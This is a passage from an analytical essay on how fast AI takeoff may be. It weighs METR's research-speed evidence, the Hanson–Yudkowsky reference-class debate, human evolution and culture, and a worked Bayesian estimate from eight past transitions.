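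*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes how some people see AI's role in research as a path to full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of the software researchers have always used. METR's result is some evidence for the first view, since ordinary tools don't usually double a field's pace in a year. But one doubling at one company doesn't show that another will follow. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up produces the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period, but the extrapolation still assumes that the returns to research hold up, which a year of data can't establish.

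### What would favour one forecast over the other

At the end of 2026, the best AI systems are improving very quickly, but people hand over only a small part of their work to them. Both forecasts allow for this. In the slow forecast, AI is at the stage eukaryotes had reached long before algae took over the ocean. In the fast one, AI is like Hanson's rising sea just before it reaches the plateau, and use looks shallow because models can't yet do whole jobs. Both forecasts predict more users and higher benchmark scores, so those won't show which forecast is right.

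A more informative measure would be how long AI takes to go from being able to do a kind of work reliably to doing most of it. Suppose AI can handle routine bookkeeping from 2027. If it does half of all bookkeeping by 2029, and later kinds of work make the same shift in months instead of years, that would strongly support the fast forecast. If each kind of work takes ten or fifteen years, as the switch to electric motors in factories did even after it began to catch on, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, regardless of how fast AI advances in the laboratory.

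The main sign to watch for inside the laboratories is a second doubling of the pace. A steady pace at twice the old one would fit Epoch's straight trend lines and be quite compatible with a gradual takeoff. If Anthropic's pace reached four times the old one by late 2027, and other companies showed the same pattern, it would be hard to argue that AI is an ordinary research tool. Designing useful tests takes judgment, so if METR's staff start finding AI-designed tests useful, the set of AI research tasks that still need people will have begun to shrink.

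World output will probably be one of the last measures to change. New companies may give an earlier sign. In the factories David studied, old plants were slow to change, but new ones could start with a motor on every machine. If companies built around AI from the start begin taking customers from established ones within two or three years, AI could spread quickly even if most existing organisations never learn to use it well.

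## How far a few past transitions can move a forecast

Data from AI companies and laboratories are direct evidence about takeoff. Past transitions are evidence only if AI resembles them in whatever determines the speed of change, and people disagree about which past cases to compare AI with.

### Choosing the cases

Hanson made the best-known attempt to forecast from past cases in a 2008 blog post, "Outside View of Singularity". An outside view starts from how similar cases turned out, while an inside view works through the details of the new case. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping better if they ask when they finished last year than if they picture where and how they will shop this year. Hanson's similar cases were the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and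 he warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception.

One commenter replied that Hanson had picked the wrong reference class, which is the set of past cases that a forecaster draws on. Farming and industry are ideas that people copied from each other, whereas AI could replace brains. The commenter compared using farming to forecast AI to studying gold and lead to predict the properties of neutron stars, and thought the relevant cases were those in which one replicator displaced another. A replicator is anything whose copies preserve its variations, such as a gene or a program. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed one such takeover in 1982, arguing that life began with self-copying minerals, which genes later displaced.

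Choosing cases by what AI might replace makes sense, but it leaves hardly any. The mineral takeover may never have happened, and nobody knows how long DNA took to displace RNA. Human culture is another candidate, but it still depends on people with genes.

Hanson answered that forecasters should collect as much relevant data as they can and use statistics to find what they can ignore, rather than begin by choosing the right data. This would be good advice with hundreds of cases, but it doesn't work with eight. Suppose only three yes-or-no differences might matter: whether the newcomer was a new replicator, whether it spread by imitation and whether it could improve itself. These combine in eight ways, so there is on average one past case for each combination, and forecasters can't tell from the data which difference affected the speed. They have to judge that from their understanding of causes,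 and people turn to the outside view to avoid relying on such judgements.

Hanson also made a more useful request, asking critics to say which cases he had missed and how including them would change his conclusions. Adding the replicator takeovers would mostly make his forecast vaguer, because none of them has a known duration.

Another commenter thought that extending trends gives only weak evidence, which stops mattering once we know more about the causes. I agree about the causes. A family history of heart disease helps a doctor assess a new patient, but it helps much less once the doctor has scanned the patient's arteries. For AI, the equivalent of the scan would be knowing how quickly research gets harder as AI improves and how much slow experiments hold research back. Nobody has measured either well, so the history still provides some evidence.

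Yudkowsky makes a related objection with an example from economics. Data from earlier decades suggested that a country could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. When the Federal Reserve tried to use this, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the relationship shifted. The economist Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that a pattern in past data can fail when the conditions behind it change. Human brains of roughly constant design have produced all technological progress so far, so a trend measured under that condition might not hold for AI that thinks faster or better. A mind that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a year of thinking in about half a minute, and Yudkowsky doubts that it would take as long as human engineers do to design the next generation of chips.

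Hanson replies that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar things before applying them to the distant future. This is fair, and Yudkowsky concedes that his own account makes only vague, qualitative predictions. But reference classes are easy to invent too. Kurzweil compares AI with the past growth of computing power, and Hanson compares it with past economic growth. Someone in an online discussion compared it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true. Yudkowsky finds that when two people choose different reference classes, each sticks with their own and stops arguing. He can at least examine a proposed cause and look for evidence of it.

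He expects the outside view to work less well when a new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. It works well for Christmas shopping because this year's is very like last year's. The past transitions are much more varied. A cell with a nucleus has so little in common with a farm that AI may fit in the class about as well as either. But if the transitions are that different, we can learn little about the speed of the next one from how fast an earlier one spread.

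### Why humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's historical argument relies on a single case, the rise of humans over the other apes. One could compare this case with AI in terms of how evolution searched for better brains, how those brains work, or what people did with them. Much of the disagreement is about whether a jump in what people could do reflects a jump in their brains.

He begins with how little evolution changed. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout. The two lineages have been separate for only a few hundred thousand generations, and natural selection is slow. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s takes about

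2 ln(N) / s

generations to spread through a population of N. With an advantage of 3 percent and half a million individuals, that comes to 875 generations. There was time for only a few hundred such changes one after another, although others could spread alongside them. Yet people have landed on the Moon. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of our "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of our impact. He infers that a small change to the design of a mind can greatly increase what it can do, and that AI developers could come across such a change too.

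Yudkowsky also sees no sign that better brains became much harder to evolve. Our ancestors' brains grew as they became more efficient. If further thinking had gained our ancestors little, their brains should have shrunk, because a smaller one could have done the same work on less energy. Evolution also took far longer to produce *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.8 million years ago, than to get from there to us. He would be astonished if engineers who took 80 years to build AI at the level of *Homo erectus* needed another 90 to match modern humans.

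That comparison is flawed because AI hasn't followed the same route. The best models can do a working week's worth of programming, yet METR's staff found the models' designs for new AI tests useless. No human ancestor had that mixture of abilities, so it is hard to say which model, if any, corresponds to *Homo erectus*.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano had replied to the argument about chimpanzees that evolution selected them for having offspring, not for anything like science or engineering. A process can make steady progress on what it selects for while other abilities change suddenly. A commenter in a later discussion gave the example of a student who learns physics for years and then picks up abstract algebra quickly. The student's ability in algebra would jump, but only because the student had been working on something else. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so Christiano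 expects usefulness to grow more smoothly.

He adds a point about probability that limits how much anyone can learn from this case. Let q be the probability, before looking at human history, that his explanation is right. Suppose also that, if it is right, humans would have pulled ahead suddenly whether or not intelligence tends to improve in jumps. Then even if intelligence improves smoothly, the chance of seeing a sudden rise was at least q. The evidence can't favour jumps by more than

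1 / q

to one. If q is 30 percent, the limit is 3.3 to one, which would move someone from even odds to 77 percent. If q is 50 percent, the limit is two to one, or 67 percent.

Yudkowsky calls Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. He argues that selecting for something else might give a different path, but that this is no reason to expect a smooth one. In his view, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change opened up many abilities at once, so such changes exist. He also doubts that weaker AI systems would transform the economy first, because he expects regulation to hold them back. He says people can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait is bureaucratic.

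He is right that the human case shows a jump is possible, but it doesn't show that AI developers will find the decisive change before they reach most of the same abilities more gradually.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's reply into two claims and gives each a rough probability. It gives 50 percent to the claim that humans would have risen much less abruptly if evolution had selected for culture all along, and 30 percent to the claim that people will keep pursuing every simple, powerful improvement to AI. If the claims are independent, the whole reply has a 15 percent chance of being correct.

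One reason to doubt the first claim is that culture may become useful quite suddenly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill will pass through about 10 people before someone gets it wrong, and at 95 percent it will pass through about 20. Small improvements in copying could therefore make culture build up much faster, even if evolution had been selecting for it from the start.

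Yet the post's author came to think a very fast takeoff only slightly more likely. The author explained in the comments that once people argue at this level of detail, they leave out most of what matters to the original question and can't be sure they are still arguing about the right thing. This seems right to me for all such arguments. If one reply has a 15 percent chance of holding, it doesn't follow that a fast takeoff has an 85 percent chance of happening.

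### Whether culture explains the jump

Pope also treats culture as central, but he concludes that human origins are no evidence about AI. In his account, nearly all of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so only genes carry improvements forward. He assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion per generation. If culture preserves one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. On this view, brains could have been improving steadily for a long time, and the jump came when people began to pass on learning that had previously been lost.

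AI developers don't waste learning on anything like that scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of testing millions of small ones and throwing away what each has learned. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, for instance if AI does AI research, but he would judge its likely speed from evidence about AI.

Yudkowsky had considered a similar objection in 2013. The objection was that if humans gained most of their advantage by learning to build on each other's knowledge, they crossed a threshold that a species can cross only once. He answered that we may be only just past it, since people share knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, whereas AI systems could copy whole skills from one another. He also asked why printing brought such large gains if humans had already crossed the important threshold.

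*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that the mechanism may carry over, because AI that helps to train better AI is much like people working out how to teach other people. It also argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, a sudden jump in AI would seem less likely, so the sudden rise that actually happened must make one seem more likely.

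The logic is sound, but it gives only the direction of the change. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 50 percent chance before learning any human history, and a gradual history would lower this to 40 percent. If they thought gradual and sudden histories equally likely, a sudden one must raise it to 60 percent, so that the two average out at 50. But if they already expected a sudden history with 90 percent probability, it raises the figure only to 51 percent:

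0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.511 ≈ 0.50

If evolution wasted as much learning as Pope thinks, a jump was likely as soon as any species found a way to keep what it learned. Human history would then be only very weak evidence about AI.

Pope may be wrong about the mechanism, though. Many animals already pass on some of what they learn, for example when their young imitate them. If passing on more was so valuable, it is puzzling that evolution didn't expand this ability much earlier. Perhaps our ancestors could already copy each other well enough, and culture took off once the average new idea spread to more than one other person. That would be a real threshold, like the one in Fermi's reactor. But imitation carries far less information than speech and doesn't convey why a technique works, so Pope could still be largely right.

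Whether AI could make a similar jump depends on how much of what it learns is currently lost. If much of what AI agents work out during a task disappears when the task ends, a reliable way to keep it could suddenly speed up progress, for the same reason that culture did. Researchers can study this in AI systems without settling what happened to our ancestors.

### What eight transitions are worth

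A worked example shows how little the past transitions can move a forecast. It starts with even odds between a fast takeoff, lasting at most two years, and a slow one, lasting longer. It then considers eight past cases: eukaryotes, algae, animals, language, farming, writing, industry and digital storage. It assumes that six look abrupt once they got going and two look gradual, which is generous to the fast forecast. The probabilities below are illustrative.

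The calculation first uses the record to estimate what transitions are generally like. Suppose that either four in five transitions end abruptly or only one in five does, and that both possibilities are equally likely at the start. The dates are so loose that one case in four ends up in the wrong category. If most transitions are abrupt, the chance that a given case looks abrupt is

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65

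and if most are gradual, it is 0.35. Each case that looks abrupt multiplies the odds by 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.86, and each case that looks gradual divides them by the same number. Six against two leaves a net four multiplications, so the odds become 1.86⁴, or about 12 to 1. That is a 92 percent chance that most transitions are abrupt.

This treats the cases as independent, which they clearly aren't. Algae and animals are both eukaryotes, and a single species produced everything on the list from language onwards. If n cases have an average correlation of ρ, they carry roughly as much information as

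n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.43, eight cases are worth about two. Cutting the evidence to a quarter in this way is only an approximation, but it leaves one multiplication instead of four. The odds are then 1.86 to 1, or 65 percent.

The calculation then has to get from transitions in general to AI. Let r be the probability that whatever set the pace of past transitions will also set the pace of AI's. If it does, assume that takeoff will be fast if most transitions are abrupt and slow if most are gradual. If it doesn't, the record is irrelevant and the odds stay even. The probability of a fast takeoff is

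r × 0.65 + (1 − r) × 0.5

People disagree about what even the human case has in common with AI, so 20 percent is a reasonable value for r. This gives a result of 53 percent, which means the record is only about 1.13 times as likely if takeoff will be fast as if it will be slow.

Someone who expects a slow takeoff could use the same cases to move the forecast the other way. The transition to algae looks abrupt if one counts only their final rise, but slow if one counts from the first eukaryote fossils. Counting six of the eight cases as slow lowers the probability of a fast takeoff to 47 percent. Yudkowsky notes that strong evidence almost never appears on both sides of an argument, so cases that can support either forecast are unlikely to be strong evidence for one of them.

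The next table shows how the 53 percent changes under stronger assumptions.

| Chance that AI shares the mechanism (r) | Eight cases worth two | Eight independent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 53% | 58% |
| 100 percent | 65% | 92% |

Better data on past transitions would barely change the forecast while r stays at 20 percent. Even if we were certain that most transitions are abrupt, the probability of a fast takeoff would be only 60 percent (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5). The update can be large only if AI shares the mechanism that set the pace of past transitions. If we assume it does, more cases and better dates would matter a great deal.

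*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* presents a model of the wider debate that limits the role of history in a similar way. In the model, past changes in economic growth help set the speed of takeoff only if there is no intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI progress until it is almost vertical. Even without an explosion, the model adjusts the historical estimate to account for how hard AI is to improve. The post classes both Yudkowsky and Christiano as expecting an explosion, so in this model past growth rates are mainly relevant to the disagreement between Hanson, who expects the economy to double every few weeks or months, and sceptics who expect doublings to take years or longer.

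One could defend a high value of r by identifying a mechanism that past transitions share with AI development. For example, if Snooks is right that each stage supplies what the next one needs, the same might be true of successive AI systems. But establishing this would take evidence from AI, such as several rounds of AI research in which each gain made the next one come sooner. Forecasters could then estimate takeoff speed directly from those rounds, and the dates of past transitions would add little.
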